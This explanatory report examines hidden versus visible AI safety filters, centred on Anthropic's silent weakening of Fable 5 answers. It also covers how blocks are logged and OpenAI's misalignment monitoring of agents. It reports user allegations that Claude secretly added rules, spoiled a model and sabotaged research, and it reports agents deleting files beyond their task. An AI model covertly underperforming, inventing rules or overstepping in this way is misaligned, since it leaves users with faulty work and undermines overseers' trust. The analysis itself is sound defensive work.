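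Researchers noticed the passage within hours. Open-model developers, a former White House adviser and a former Anthropic researcher objected (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). On 10 June, Anthropic announced that it would make the safeguard visible. In its explanation, Anthropic called the original choice "the wrong tradeoff" (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). Flagged requests would now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and the API would return a reason. The next day, Anthropic revised the system card and listed the change at the front.

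Anthropic soon withdrew Fable 5 for another reason, a US government directive of 12 June about a way to bypass the model's cybersecurity safeguards. The model returned on 1 July. Alberto's *Fable is Back* quotes Anthropic's announcement, which again promised to tell users when their requests were blocked.

The hidden safeguard did not switch models, and the system card disclosed it. The cybersecurity and biology fallbacks did switch models, but they came with a notice from the first day. Some reports confused the two. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* described Fable 5 as quietly sending requests to a lesser model and said that the documentation did not disclose this. Futurism's *Anthropic Was So Concerned About Its New Mythos-Based Model's Power* also described a secret switch to weaker models. Checking the model's name in the response, which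 exposed the Codex switch in February, would not have revealed the hidden safeguard, because Fable 5 wrote the answer itself.

### The case for hiding

Anthropic mainly argued that people can probe a visible block to learn its limits. It said that visible safeguards therefore have to be robust, which takes time, while hidden ones can be targeted more narrowly. According to Anthropic, using hidden safeguards had let it release the model quickly with very few false positives.

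Hiding an intervention would have a real benefit if it reduced false positives. When Anthropic switched to visible fallback, it warned that users might see more of them. A reader of *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay critical of the policy, soon reported a fallback while using Fable 5 to check the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. The visible biology filter was even broader. When a writer for Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?", Opus 4.8 answered instead.

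Suppose a visible filter wrongly stops 60 of every 10,000 requests from machine-learning researchers, and a hidden one wrongly weakens three. The hidden filter does less harm overall unless each of its mistakes does more than 20 times as much harm as a visible one. That is possible, because a researcher loses a few minutes or accepts a somewhat weaker model after a visible mistake, but may spend weeks building on faulty code after a hidden one. Anthropic's estimate of 0.03% is not enough to decide which filter does less harm, because it covers all affected traffic, including correct interventions.

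*Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* also asks why, if hiding works better, Anthropic did not hide its cybersecurity and biology filters, where misuse seems more dangerous. Anthropic's statement suggests that it hid the AI development safeguard to launch sooner, because it did not yet have a visible filter that was robust enough. But that would justify hiding the safeguard only temporarily, and Anthropic announced a visible replacement one day after launch.

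### What users lose

When a visible filter makes a mistake, the user can report it. Fable 5 was soon answering the protein question normally. In August, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives. In November, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported that Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Anthropic said the newer safeguards were just as robust, so developers can apparently narrow a visible filter without weakening it.

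These figures do not prove that complaints led to the improvements. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to find false positives, and may have found many of them itself. But a reviewer can't always tell whether a request for help with a training system came from a competitor or a student. The student knows who sent it, but has no reason to complain without knowing that the filter acted.

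Hidden weakening can also spoil research. Suppose a doctoral student asks Fable 5 to implement a new method for training safer models. The safeguard misclassifies the project as frontier development and weakens the answer without notice, so the code runs but trains the model badly. The student concludes that the method doesn't work and publishes that result. If Fable 5 had refused, the student would have used another tool.

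Anthropic's test results show how a visible fallback avoids this problem. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of coding tasks, Fable 5 scored 84.3%, while Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, scored 88%. Anthropic could also report that 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts triggered a safety refusal and continued on Opus 4.8, which scored 82.7% by itself, so readers can see that the filter probably accounts for some of the gap. If the safeguard had weakened those attempts without a record, Fable 5 would have looked like a worse model.

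The scope of a hidden safeguard can grow unnoticed. The boundary of "frontier LLM development" is unclear because research on making models safer uses much of the same code as research on making them more capable. If Anthropic had widened the filter a few months later, users might have noticed worse answers, but they could not have told whether the cause was a wider filter or an ordinary decline in quality. The intervention can also have unintended harmful effects. Anthropic found that early prototypes made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly and led to apparent distress, but said that the launched version did not increase apparent distress.

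Hiding an intervention also affects trust. The risk was unevenly spread, so the overall figure of 0.03% understates it for the organisations most exposed. If all the affected traffic came from 0.1% of organisations, and they sent 0.1% of all requests, the safeguard would have weakened 30% of their requests, or 3% if they were heavy users who sent 1% of all requests.

The next table shows how much suspicion would be justified in each case if 5% of ordinary answers and 50% of weakened answers were bad.

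| User | Requests weakened | Bad answers that come from weakened requests |
|---|---|---|
| Average user | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| Affected organisation, heavy user | 3% | 24% |
| Affected organisation, average user | 30% | 81% |

The average user who blamed the safeguard for a bad answer would almost always be wrong, while a user at one of the most affected organisations would usually be right. Neither could tell which group they were in, so a researcher working near the boundary of what the safeguard covers would have to check every answer in case it was deliberately poor, or stop using the model.

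Telling users about a fallback does not settle whether the restriction behind it is fair. Nathan Lambert, who develops open models, accepted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that Anthropic was entitled to use visible filters but objected to the unannounced weakening. Willison welcomed the notices but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction on AI development entirely. Others argued that the restriction concentrated power in the company that imposed it.

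### The allegations of November 2026

Five months later, users accused Claude of sabotaging their work, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Claude сам собі вигадує правила*, a news report that credits TechCrunch. Pietro Schirano, a startup founder, said that Claude models tried to sabotage AI research at every stage and, when challenged, admitted mistakes without explaining them. Jake Kozloski, head of the dating company Keeper.AI, said that Claude had secretly added rules to ignore users' preferences about skin tone and had deliberately spoiled a model for estimating IQ. He published extracts from work logs.

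Edwin Arbus of Anthropic's communications team denied that the company had trained Claude to sabotage work. He said Anthropic had weakened answers about AI research when serving requests only during the first two days of Fable 5, and he called that a mistake. He attributed some of the behaviour to "overcaution", in which Claude sticks too rigidly to rules it has made for itself during a long task. He said this also happens outside AI research and in Anthropic's own work.

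He also acknowledged that Anthropic had more recently limited some of Fable 5.2's abilities that could greatly speed up AI development. Playtech's *AI-ul Claude ar strica intenționat munca utilizatorilor, dar Anthropic neagă categoric* reports that the company did this through training and states in its documentation that ordinary programming is unaffected. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi notes that METR, an outside evaluation group, had tested an early version that was better at AI research than the released model. Zvi suggests that Anthropic may have weakened the model to stay below a threshold in its own safety policy, but this is a guess about motive.

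Anthropic's reply makes several separate claims, and each needs different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence that could test it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic did not train Claude to sabotage work | An outside review of the training data and instructions |
| Anthropic has not weakened answers while serving requests since June | The history of the serving system's settings, and records of the disputed sessions |
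| The model followed rules it had made up | Complete work logs, including messages between agents |
| Fable 5.2's trained limits do not affect ordinary programming | A comparison of versions with and without the limits on ordinary programming tasks |

A denial has some value because it commits the company to a position that evidence could later contradict. But a particular user cannot learn from it why their code failed, since a mistake, an overcautious rule, a trained limit and a deliberate intervention can all produce the same faulty program. Kozloski's logs may show what the agents did and when, but they cannot show what Anthropic intended.

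Questioning the model does not help much either. Drew Breunig, the founder of Cmpnd, pointed out that a model almost always apologises after a session goes badly, even if its decision was right. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* includes an interview in which Fable 5 objected to hidden weakening, but the model had first searched the web for the policy, and the essay acknowledges that press coverage probably influenced its answers.

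The comparison in the last row of the table would need many tasks. If the unrestricted version solves 80% of them and the restricted version 70%, an auditor would need to give each version about 290 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Most customers have neither the unrestricted version nor the time, so an independent auditor with access to both versions would have to run the comparison.

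Anthropic's conduct in June affects how people read the denial. The company disclosed an unpopular policy in its own document, which is evidence of its candour. But it also showed that it was willing to weaken answers without notice, so users could no longer treat the absence of a notice as proof that an answer had not been weakened.

The old document also caused confusion. On 27 November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Restricts Claude Fable 5 on Frontier AI Development Tasks* presented the 9 June policy as current, more than five months after Anthropic replaced it. Arbus said some of the criticism relied on the same outdated card. A provider that withdraws a policy should therefore mark every old copy it still publishes with the date the policy ended.

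### What existing rules require

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which the company published in January 2026 and uses in training, says the model itself should be open when it declines all or part of a task. It describes giving a watered-down answer while presenting it as a full effort as a form of dishonesty. Claude does not always have to give its reasons, but it should tell users what it can't help with so that they can look elsewhere.

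OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, reaches a similar position through a general rule on honesty. Under the February 2025 version, a model should not mislead users by deliberately withholding information that would materially change their understanding. The fact that an answer is intentionally poor is surely such information. The rule is a default, however, and in that version instructions from OpenAI or a developer could override it.

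These rules apply to the model's behaviour, but Anthropic's hidden safeguard was part of the system around the model. A model might not detect that someone had altered its prompt or steered its activations, and could sincerely present the result as its best work. The model would not have broken the constitution's rule, but the user would still have received the kind of answer the rule is meant to prevent. Anthropic's reversal brought its filters closer to the standard it had already set for Claude.

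Email has long faced a similar problem. RFC 5321, the 2008 standard for transferring mail, calls for a server to deliver a message or return it with a notice of failure. Because the volume of spam makes this impractical, the standard permits servers to drop mail without telling the sender. But it calls the practice "extremely dangerous" and warns that misuse could undermine confidence in email. It recommends silent dropping only when confidence is very high that a message is seriously fraudulent or otherwise inappropriate.

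Email servers also have a reason for silence that AI providers lack. Spammers often forge the sender's address, so a failure notice may go to a stranger. An API returns its response to the program that made the request, so a notice cannot reach the wrong person through a forged address. A filter that estimates whether a programming task counts as frontier development is also unlikely to reach the level of confidence that RFC 5321 requires. Finally, the user may act on a weakened answer, whereas a dropped email gives its recipient nothing false to rely on.

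### Three separate disclosures

A provider can disclose that a policy exists, that it acted in a particular case, and why it acted. The cases so far combine these in different ways:

| Case | Does the public know of the policy? | Does the user learn that it acted? | Does the user learn why? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5's original limit on AI development | Yes, from the system card but not the launch post | No | No |
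| Fable 5's cybersecurity and biology fallbacks | Yes | Yes, each time | Yes, by broad category |
| Codex's switch to GPT-5.2, before the notices | Partly, from a general warning and later a help page | Only from the model's name in the logs | No |
| ChatGPT's routing of sensitive conversations | Yes | Only on request | Only in general terms |
| Fable 5.2's trained limits | Yes | There is no separate event to report | Only in general terms |

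Disclosing the policy lets customers choose another product and critics challenge the rule. This worked in June, when researchers read the system card and Anthropic changed the policy a day later. It would have worked better if the launch post had mentioned the fourth safeguard, since few customers read a 319-page system card before they try a model.

When a limit is built in through training, this general disclosure is the only notice customers can get. Fable 5.2 does not produce a normal answer that a filter then replaces with a weaker one, so the provider cannot send a notice each time the limit takes effect. Customers need to know in advance which kinds of work the limit affects and by how much. A statement that ordinary programming is unaffected helps a web developer, but someone who trains small models for a hospital would still not know whether the limit affects their work.

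Telling users when a safety intervention has affected their request lets them rephrase it, use another tool or discard the result. This notice can also help people probe the filter, but the provider can admit that it has withheld help without giving the reason. An unexplained refusal reveals less than an explained one and does not mislead users about the quality of an answer. To justify secretly weakening answers, a provider would have to show that doing so prevents much more harm than an unexplained refusal, and that the extra protection is worth the damage to users it flags by mistake. Anthropic's public statements did not make that comparison.

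The reason for a block is the easiest of the three to withhold, because a detailed explanation can help someone get around the filter. A broad category is often enough for an honest user, though the right amount of detail depends on who receives the notice.

Some interventions do not need a notice each time. A shadow deployment, for example, does not change what the user receives, so a general statement about monitoring may be enough. Silence might also be defensible for traffic that is almost certainly fraudulent, as it is for email. But if a filter stops or changes an answer that someone may rely on, the system should at least tell them that this happened.

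## What should the log of a block record?

A notice helps the person who receives an answer today. If the woman with the flooded kitchen complains in March that nobody responded to her letter, the insurer will have to find the request from November, see which filter acted and why, and trace what reached the claims handler. It can do this from the audit log only if the programs recorded the details at the time, because the filter's version, threshold and settings may have changed since.

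### A sample record

In this invented record, the insurer's own output filter has blocked the summary of her letter, and the connecting code has passed on a halt message:

```json
{
  "record_id": "L-1187",
  "sequence": 48213,
  "time": "2026-11-12T10:42:07Z",
  "trace_id": "7f3a91",
  "case_id": "claim-5520",
  "caller": "letter-summariser",
  "model": "model-a-2026-09",
  "stage": "output",
  "filter": "self-harm-filter",
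  "filter_version": "3.2",
  "policy_version": "2026-10-01",
  "chars_checked": 812,
  "chars_total": 812,
  "check_status": "completed",
  "category": "self_harm",
  "score": 0.83,
  "threshold": 0.70,
  "native_reason": null,
  "action": "block",
  "passed_on": "halt_message",
  "actions_completed": [],
  "notified": ["trained-staff-queue"],
  "text_ref": "restricted/L-1187",
  "text_hash": "9c41...",
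  "delete_text_after": "2027-02-10",
  "previous_hash": "b207...",
  "hash": "e85d..."
}
```

| Reviewer's question | Fields | What they make possible |
|---|---|---|
| Which request was it? | Record ID, time, trace ID, case ID, caller, model | Finding the letter and every other step of the same task |
| Which check acted? | Stage, filter, filter version, policy version | Repeating the check, or linking a rise in blocks to an update |
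| Did the filter read everything? | Characters checked and in total | Finding text that passed only because nobody checked it |
| What was the verdict? | Check status, category, score, threshold, native reason | Telling a clear case from a marginal one, and a verdict from a crash |
| What happened next? | Action, what was passed on, actions completed | Finding silent drops and half-finished work |
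| Who was told? | Notified | Checking that the halt reached someone who could act on it |
| Where is the text? | Text reference, text hash, deletion date | Reviewing the block without copying the text into the log |
| Has anyone changed the log? | Sequence number, previous hash, hash | Detecting edited or deleted records |

The score and threshold let the insurer test a new threshold before adopting it. If it wants to raise the threshold from 0.70 to 0.85, it can count the past blocks that scored between the two, including this one, and read some of them. To test a lower threshold, it would also need the scores of texts that passed. Scores from different versions of a filter may not be comparable, which is another reason to record the version.

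When a provider's filter acts, the insurer may receive only a stop reason. The code should then put that reason in "native_reason" and leave the score and threshold null, because a made-up score of 1.0 would look like a very confident verdict.

The "passed_on" field would have exposed the insurer's original mistake, because "block" would have appeared in the same record as "empty_string". But the filter can't detect what the connecting code does with its verdict, so that code has to fill in the field itself or write a second record with the same trace ID. An entry under "notified" shows only that notice of the halt reached a queue, so a later record has to show that a person opened the notice.

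If a reviewer decides that the block was a mistake, the program should write a new record that refers to the original record, L-1187, and leave the original unchanged. Otherwise nobody could tell later what the staff knew at the time.

### What Bedrock and gateways record

Amazon Bedrock can supply much of this information. AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API in your application* (2026) describes a response that lists each policy the text matched and the action for each match. For hate, violence and similar categories, the response gives the filter's confidence on a four-step scale from "NONE" to "HIGH" and the filter strength the customer chose. For checks on whether an answer fits its source material, it gives a numerical score and threshold. It also gives the number of characters the guardrail checked and the total. AWS's *GuardrailAssessment* page also lists the guardrail's identifier and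 version.

By default, Bedrock returns only the findings that breach the customer's settings. A customer can request the full output, which also includes findings that did not breach them, except for word lists and custom text patterns. An operator could use this output to study what a stricter guardrail would have blocked.

These details arrive in the response, so the calling program has to save them. Bedrock can also write invocation logs, which hold full requests and responses with their metadata, but AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* notes that this logging is off by default. If the insurer turned it on after the complaint in March, it would have no invocation logs from November. Neither the response nor the invocation logs show what the insurer's own code did with the response, so the insurer has to record that itself.

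A gateway may record guardrail blocks in both a trace and an audit log, and the audit log may be less complete. The gateway described in Redpanda's *Review Blocked Requests* records guardrail activity in each request's trace. Its audit log also marks a call as "Denied" or "Masked" and names the guardrail, but only when the gateway ran the check itself. If Bedrock enforced the guardrail, the audit log does not attribute the block to the guardrail. An auditor using only that log would therefore count no guardrail blocks at a company that used only Bedrock guardrails, even if there had been many.

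### Is there a common format?

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording how a request moves through several programs. It records each step as a *span*, with named attributes for details such as the model and the number of tokens. Shared names for guardrail decisions would let a company search for blocks across all its products, but OpenTelemetry does not seem to have settled on any. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists attributes for models, tool calls, evaluation scores and finish reasons, but none for guardrails. A finish reason of "content_filter" shows that a filter acted, but does not give the filter's name, version or score.

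OpenTelemetry moved its conventions for generative AI to a separate repository in June 2026. They were still in development on 21 August, with no official release, according to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026). Wang's overview covers model calls, agents, tools and evaluation results, but not guardrail fields.

Vendors have invented their own names in the meantime. Mend, a software security company, uses attributes such as "gen_ai.guardrail.action", which look like part of the standard. It marks a span as an error only if the guardrail crashed, because a block means the check worked. A search for errors will therefore miss the blocks, as with the providers' success codes.

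Microsoft's format is more detailed, though *Interface GuardrailDetails* requires only the decision and the type of content or action that the guardrail checked. Optional fields cover the versions of the guardrail and its policy, a reason, a hash of the input, and whether the guardrail modified the content. Each check gets its own span under the operation it protects, so a reader can see which of several guardrails blocked a tool call. *Interface GuardrailFinding* adds a category, severity and optional score for each finding. It has no dedicated field for the threshold, so a reader who sees a score of 0.95 cannot tell whether the filter blocks at 0.5 or 0.94.

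In Microsoft's sample code, the record starts with the decision "ALLOW", and the program changes it to "DENY" after the check. A developer who copies this should make sure a crash between those two lines cannot leave "ALLOW" as the recorded decision.

### Rules that count blocks

Security teams search logs automatically for signs of an attack. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Guardrails Detected Multiple Policy Violations Within a Single Blocked Request* (2024) is a rule for this purpose. Every ten minutes, it searches the past hour of Bedrock's invocation logs as follows:

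1. It selects requests with the policy action "BLOCKED".
2. It counts the policies that each request matched and keeps requests with more than one match.
3. It groups those requests by number of matches, user, model and cloud account.
4. It lists the groups with the most requests first.

Elastic reasons that someone who breaks several policies at once is more likely to be acting deliberately. The inference is weak, and Elastic gives the rule a low severity and lists honest misunderstandings and overly strict policies as causes of false alarms. In AWS's example of a block, the text matches a ban on discussing cars and also contains the name Zaid. A customer who gives his name before asking about cars could therefore count as breaking several policies. At the insurer, a distressed letter containing a phone number might also count as several violations.

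The user field can also mislead. The insurer's summariser probably sends every letter to Bedrock under one account, so the rule would attribute all the blocks to one user, who would look very suspicious. The sample record avoids this by listing the caller and the case separately.

Elastic's rule comes with instructions for investigators to read the account's prompts and responses from the last 24 hours, so it depends on logs that contain text. detection.fyi's *AWS Bedrock Model Invocation Logging Disabled or Modified* warns that an intruder can delete the logging configuration or redirect the logs, which disables every rule that relies on them. Operators should therefore also log changes to the logging settings, preferably in a separate system.

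### Should the log keep the blocked text?

Record L-1187 does not include the summary that the filter blocked. Without that text, nobody can judge whether the block was a mistake. A researcher found mistaken blocks in the Jev study by reading the answers. But blocked text often contains private or dangerous material, and many engineers may have access to an ordinary log.

A log can expose the sensitive data that a filter blocks or masks. Prowler, a cloud security company, warns that when a Bedrock guardrail blocks or masks a credit card number, the invocation logs still hold the number in plain text. The guardrail's assessment can also leak data. When AWS's sample guardrail replaces "Zaid" with a tag, the assessment lists "ZAID" as the text that matched.

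The insurer could keep the full text, a redacted version or only a hash.

| What the insurer keeps | What a reviewer can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | Judge the block and run the filter again | A leak exposes everything the filter withheld |
| Redacted text | Judge many blocks without learning whom they concern | Redaction may remove the words that triggered the filter |
| Hash | Confirm that a copy from elsewhere is exactly what the filter checked | Nobody can judge the block from the hash alone |

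Redaction works well for the insurer's letters because a program can mask the customer's name and address and leave the sentence about hurting herself, which the reviewer needs to read. Redaction works less well for a filter against chemical weapons, because the dangerous details are the evidence the reviewer needs. Strict limits on access to the log are more useful for that filter.

A hash is most useful for text that someone else still has. The insurer keeps its customers' letters, so a hash of the input could prove which letter the filter checked. The blocked summary may exist nowhere else. Running the model again would probably produce different wording, and therefore a different hash.

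An ordinary hash protects short or predictable text poorly. There are 10 billion possible ten-digit phone numbers, so a computer that calculates a billion hashes a second could try them all in ten seconds and find the match. A keyed hash prevents this by mixing in a secret key, as long as the key doesn't leak.

Separate access rights let the insurer keep the text without showing it to everyone who uses the log. Engineers could search records like L-1187, which contain no text. Trained reviewers could read redacted summaries, and a few named people could open the full text for a stated reason. The system would log each time they did so. This takes staff time, and a small company may have only one person to fill all these roles.

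Reviewers can estimate how often the filter is wrong by reading a random sample of blocks. If the insurer has 4,000 blocks and reviewers find 30 mistakes in a random sample of 200, the estimated error rate is 15%, plus or minus about five percentage points. The insurer could keep the sample longer and delete the remaining texts sooner. But the sample is little help to a particular customer who complains, since her letter will probably not be in it.

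### How long do Anthropic and OpenAI keep flagged content?

Anthropic normally deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days. If its classifiers flag a chat as a violation of its usage policy, it keeps the inputs and outputs for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*. After the text is deleted, a score can still show that the chat was flagged, but nobody can check whether the flag was correct.

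Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has retained traffic from all its Mythos-class models, including Fable 5, for 30 days. This applies even to customers whose agreements otherwise exempt them from data retention.

OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for its API for up to 30 days by default. They may contain prompts, responses and classifier results. OpenAI can keep them longer if the law requires it or if doing so is reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people. It gives no separate maximum for flagged content, so a customer cannot tell when a flagged prompt will be deleted.

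Approved OpenAI customers can have their content left out of these logs, but OpenAI still keeps images that a classifier identifies as possible child sexual abuse material. It can also impose "Safety Retention" on particular customers and models to investigate or prevent severe risks, and may then store flagged content and have people review it. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed another approach, which looks for risks across several interactions while keeping the promise not to retain content. Customers who use it must provide storage that they control.

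The providers keep these logs to enforce their own policies, so the insurer needs its own log and deletion date. The sample record's 90-day limit would be too short for the complaint in March. By then, the insurer could still show that a filter blocked the summary and that a staff queue received the halt, but not what the summary contained. A longer limit would help, as would a rule that suspends deletion as soon as a customer complains.

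### How a hash chain reveals changes

An employee who ignored the letter might later try to edit the log. A *hash chain* makes such edits detectable by including the previous record's hash in the calculation of each new one:

h_i = H(h_(i-1) || r_i)

Here r_i is the new record, h_(i-1) is the previous hash, || is concatenation, and H is the hash function. The chain starts from a fixed value, h_0.

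In a toy hash chain, each record is a filter score in thousandths, so 0.91 becomes 910. To calculate a hash, we write the previous hash in front of the new record and take the remainder after dividing the resulting number by 997. For the first record, we use 000 as the previous hash.

| Record | Score | Joined number | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 910 | 000910 | 910 |
| 2 | 870 | 910870 | 609 |
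| 3 | 640 | 609640 | 473 |

If someone changes the second score from 870 to 370, the joined number becomes 910370, and its hash is 109 instead of 609. If they also replace that hash to hide the change, the third hash becomes 967 instead of 473, and they would have to recalculate every later hash as well.

The toy function is easy to cheat because many different numbers leave the same remainder. Real logs use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two records with the same hash. Even so, someone who controls the whole log can change a record and recalculate the rest of the chain. They can also delete the last few records and leave a shorter chain that is still valid. The insurer can detect either change if it regularly sends the latest hash to an outside party, but only for records that existed when it last sent one.

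Deleting private text could break the chain too. If L-1187 contained the full summary, the record's hash would no longer match after the insurer removed the summary in February. So the record holds only a reference to the summary and a keyed hash of it, and the insurer can delete the summary from its separate store without changing the record.

A hash chain cannot reveal an event that no program recorded. If the filter had blocked four summaries and the code had logged only three, the three hashes in the table would still be correct. Sequence numbers would not help either, since the code assigns a number only when it writes a record.

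OpenAI had a failure of this kind in its audit logs for API customers. In November 2025, it split a large service into smaller ones and left out a setting that one of the new services needed to publish audit events. The missing events recorded account changes, such as new API keys and users, not filter blocks. A separate fault had disrupted the monitoring, and OpenAI had no alert for a fall in the number of events. It discovered the gap in February 2026 after customers reported it. It could reconstruct some of the events from other data, but not who had made each change. A hash chain over the remaining records would have shown no error. An operator has to compare the log with an independent count to find such a gap.

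### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires automatic logs for *high-risk* systems. These include AI used for recruitment, credit scoring, and pricing life or health insurance, as well as AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products. A program that only summarises letters about household claims is probably not high-risk, so the requirement would not apply to it.

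Three articles of the Act deal with logs:

- **Article 12** requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must cover events that help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its release, and oversee its operation.
- **Article 19** requires the provider, meaning the company that develops the system or puts its name on it, to keep the logs under its control for at least six months.
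- **Article 26** sets the same minimum for logs under the control of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

Other laws, particularly data protection laws, can change these periods. Banks and some other financial institutions keep the logs as part of the records that financial law already requires.

Article 12 does not mention safety filters or require a system to log every block. It specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where the log must include the time of each use and the input that led to a match. For other systems, whether a block must be logged depends on its effect. Suppose a recruitment system leaves an applicant unranked because a filter flagged the word "explosives" in her account of her work as a bomb-disposal officer. That block affects her chance of a job, so Article 12 would probably require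 a record of it. The case for logging is much weaker if the filter removes a swear word from a draft that nobody uses.

Anthropic and OpenAI normally keep API data for 30 days, which is less than the six-month minimum, so the developer of the recruitment system would need its own log. Outside biometric identification, the articles do not expressly require the log to contain full prompts or answers. A record like L-1187 might therefore satisfy them even after the text was deleted at the end of the insurer's 90 days.

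None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through amendments that took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. Leaseurope, a leasing trade association, reports that the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products. The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) explains that the delay should allow time for the necessary standards and support to be ready.

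The standards for logging are still unfinished. The international standard ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, describes common requirements and an information model for recording events. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that it had reached its final draft, and it was still listed at that stage in September. In June, a related European standard, EN 18229-1, was at the earlier enquiry stage, in which national standards bodies comment and vote on a draft.

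VDE's *A look into draft standards for AI system logging* describes the European draft, which refers to the international one and is meant to support compliance with the AI Act. Under the draft, developers use risk management to identify which events to log. A developer who never considers what happens when a filter blocks something by mistake could follow that process and still leave blocks out of the log.

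## Who else should be told about a block, and how much?

The insurer's log shows that the halt reached a queue for trained staff. The claims handler who opens the customer's file, the engineer who runs the summariser and the provider that hosts the model may also need to know about it. They need different details because each can fix a different problem.

| Audience | What they can do with a notice | What they need to know |
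|---|---|---|
| The person using the product, such as the claims handler | Read the original letter, rephrase a request or report a mistake | What is missing, who withheld it and whom to contact |
| The organisation operating it, such as the insurer | Find the affected work, repair half-finished actions and adjust the filter | Request numbers, stage, category and completed actions |
| The provider's reviewers | Correct a false positive, restrict an abuser or restore access | Request number, time, model and a short description of the task |

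The handler doesn't need the filter's score, and the provider doesn't need the customer's name. Too much detail can also help someone probe the filter. But a provider's reviewers often can't judge an action without help. If an agent deletes 300 files, only the person who set the task knows whether they wanted that.

### OpenAI's misalignment monitoring

OpenAI's misalignment monitoring passes that question back to the customer. It looks for agents on OpenAI's Astra models that may have misunderstood their instructions while accessing or transferring sensitive data or making destructive changes. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* explains how it works in the API:

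1. The agent works as usual while a separate system reviews its reasoning and actions. The review is asynchronous, so the agent does not wait for a verdict.
2. If the system finds a possible problem, it tries to block the rest of the conversation.
3. The calling program receives status 403, which means that the server refuses the request, and the code "misalignment_policy_violation". If an answer is already streaming, the error can arrive after some of the text.
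4. OpenAI sends an event called "safety.alert.created" to the operator's server, if the operator has set up a *webhook*, an address for automatic messages. The event contains an identifier for the alert but no details.
5. The operator's server checks that the event is genuine, acknowledges it and uses the identifier to request the alert itself.
6. A person compares the agent's actions with the intended task.

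OpenAI's *Retrieve a safety alert* defines the alert's fields. For an agent that deleted files, the main ones might look like this:

```json
{
  "error_type": "potentially_unintended_destructive_activity",
  "reason": "Potentially unintended destructive activity.",
  "request_paused": true,
  "model": "gpt-6-astra",
  "response_id": "resp_907",
  "request_id": "req_481"
}
```

Fetching the details separately keeps them out of any general log that stores incoming events. The request also requires an API key with its own permission, so an operator can let many programs react to an alert but only a few read its details.

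Coverage depends on how the application preserves the conversation. OpenAI can stop later requests if the application uses the Responses API with at least one of three features: stored reasoning, a connection that stays open (a WebSocket) or OpenAI's tool for condensing long histories. Without any of these features, a Responses request can still trigger an alert, but the agent carries on unless the operator's own code stops it. However, OpenAI's help page mentions monitoring only for applications that use one of these features, so operators of other Responses applications cannot count on getting alerts. The system does not monitor Chat Completions.

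Suppose the insurer tells an agent to delete duplicate customer files, and the agent treats customers with the same surname as duplicates. If it deletes a file every two seconds and the block takes effect after 90 seconds, it will have deleted about 45 files. The block does not restore them. Because the alert does not list them, the insurer has to use the request and response numbers to find the deletions in its own records.

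The "request_paused" field is also easy to misread. "True" means OpenAI registered a block, not that execution stopped. A deletion job the agent has already started on the insurer's server may keep running, so the insurer should stop the job and check the files.

OpenAI derives the reason from the error type, so it is less informative than it looks. Customers with zero data retention, the strictest privacy arrangement, get the least explanation because their reason is null. A "not found" error in response to a request for details does not prove that the alert was false, since the same error is returned when an alert is missing, incomplete or inaccessible to the operator's key. OpenAI warns that alerts are not a complete history, so the operator should save each alert and each 403 error in its own log.

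According to OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?*, people who use ChatGPT or Codex directly can open "Review findings" when a chat is paused, read an explanation and sometimes let the agent continue. The monitoring stays on and may pause the chat again. On mobile or with zero data retention, OpenAI may end the chat without a detailed explanation. In the API, a stopped conversation cannot resume, even though the error has an optional field for instructions on continuing. A person using another company's product sees only what that company chooses to show.

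Companies may also need two webhooks to receive every alert if some of their programmers sign in to Codex with an API key and others with a ChatGPT account. Alerts about API key users go to the API project, while alerts about ChatGPT account users go to the company's ChatGPT workspace. The workspace has a separate event, "safety.org_alert.created", which only a workspace owner can set up.

### Restricting one user instead of everyone

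When a provider detects misuse, it may know only which company sent the request. A *safety identifier* is a code, sent with each request, that distinguishes one end user from another. OpenAI recommends these identifiers but does not require them. Its *Safety best practices* suggests hashing a username or email address, or using a session number for visitors who have not logged in. A keyed hash is safer, as in the audit log. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes a gateway that can pass the identifiers to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

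Suppose a university runs a chatbot for 5,000 students, and one student sends many suspicious cybersecurity requests. OpenAI may temporarily cut off the whole university unless the requests carry an identifier for each student, in which case it may cut off only that student, after human review and warnings. The university can ask OpenAI's support team to restore access before the seven-day restriction ends.

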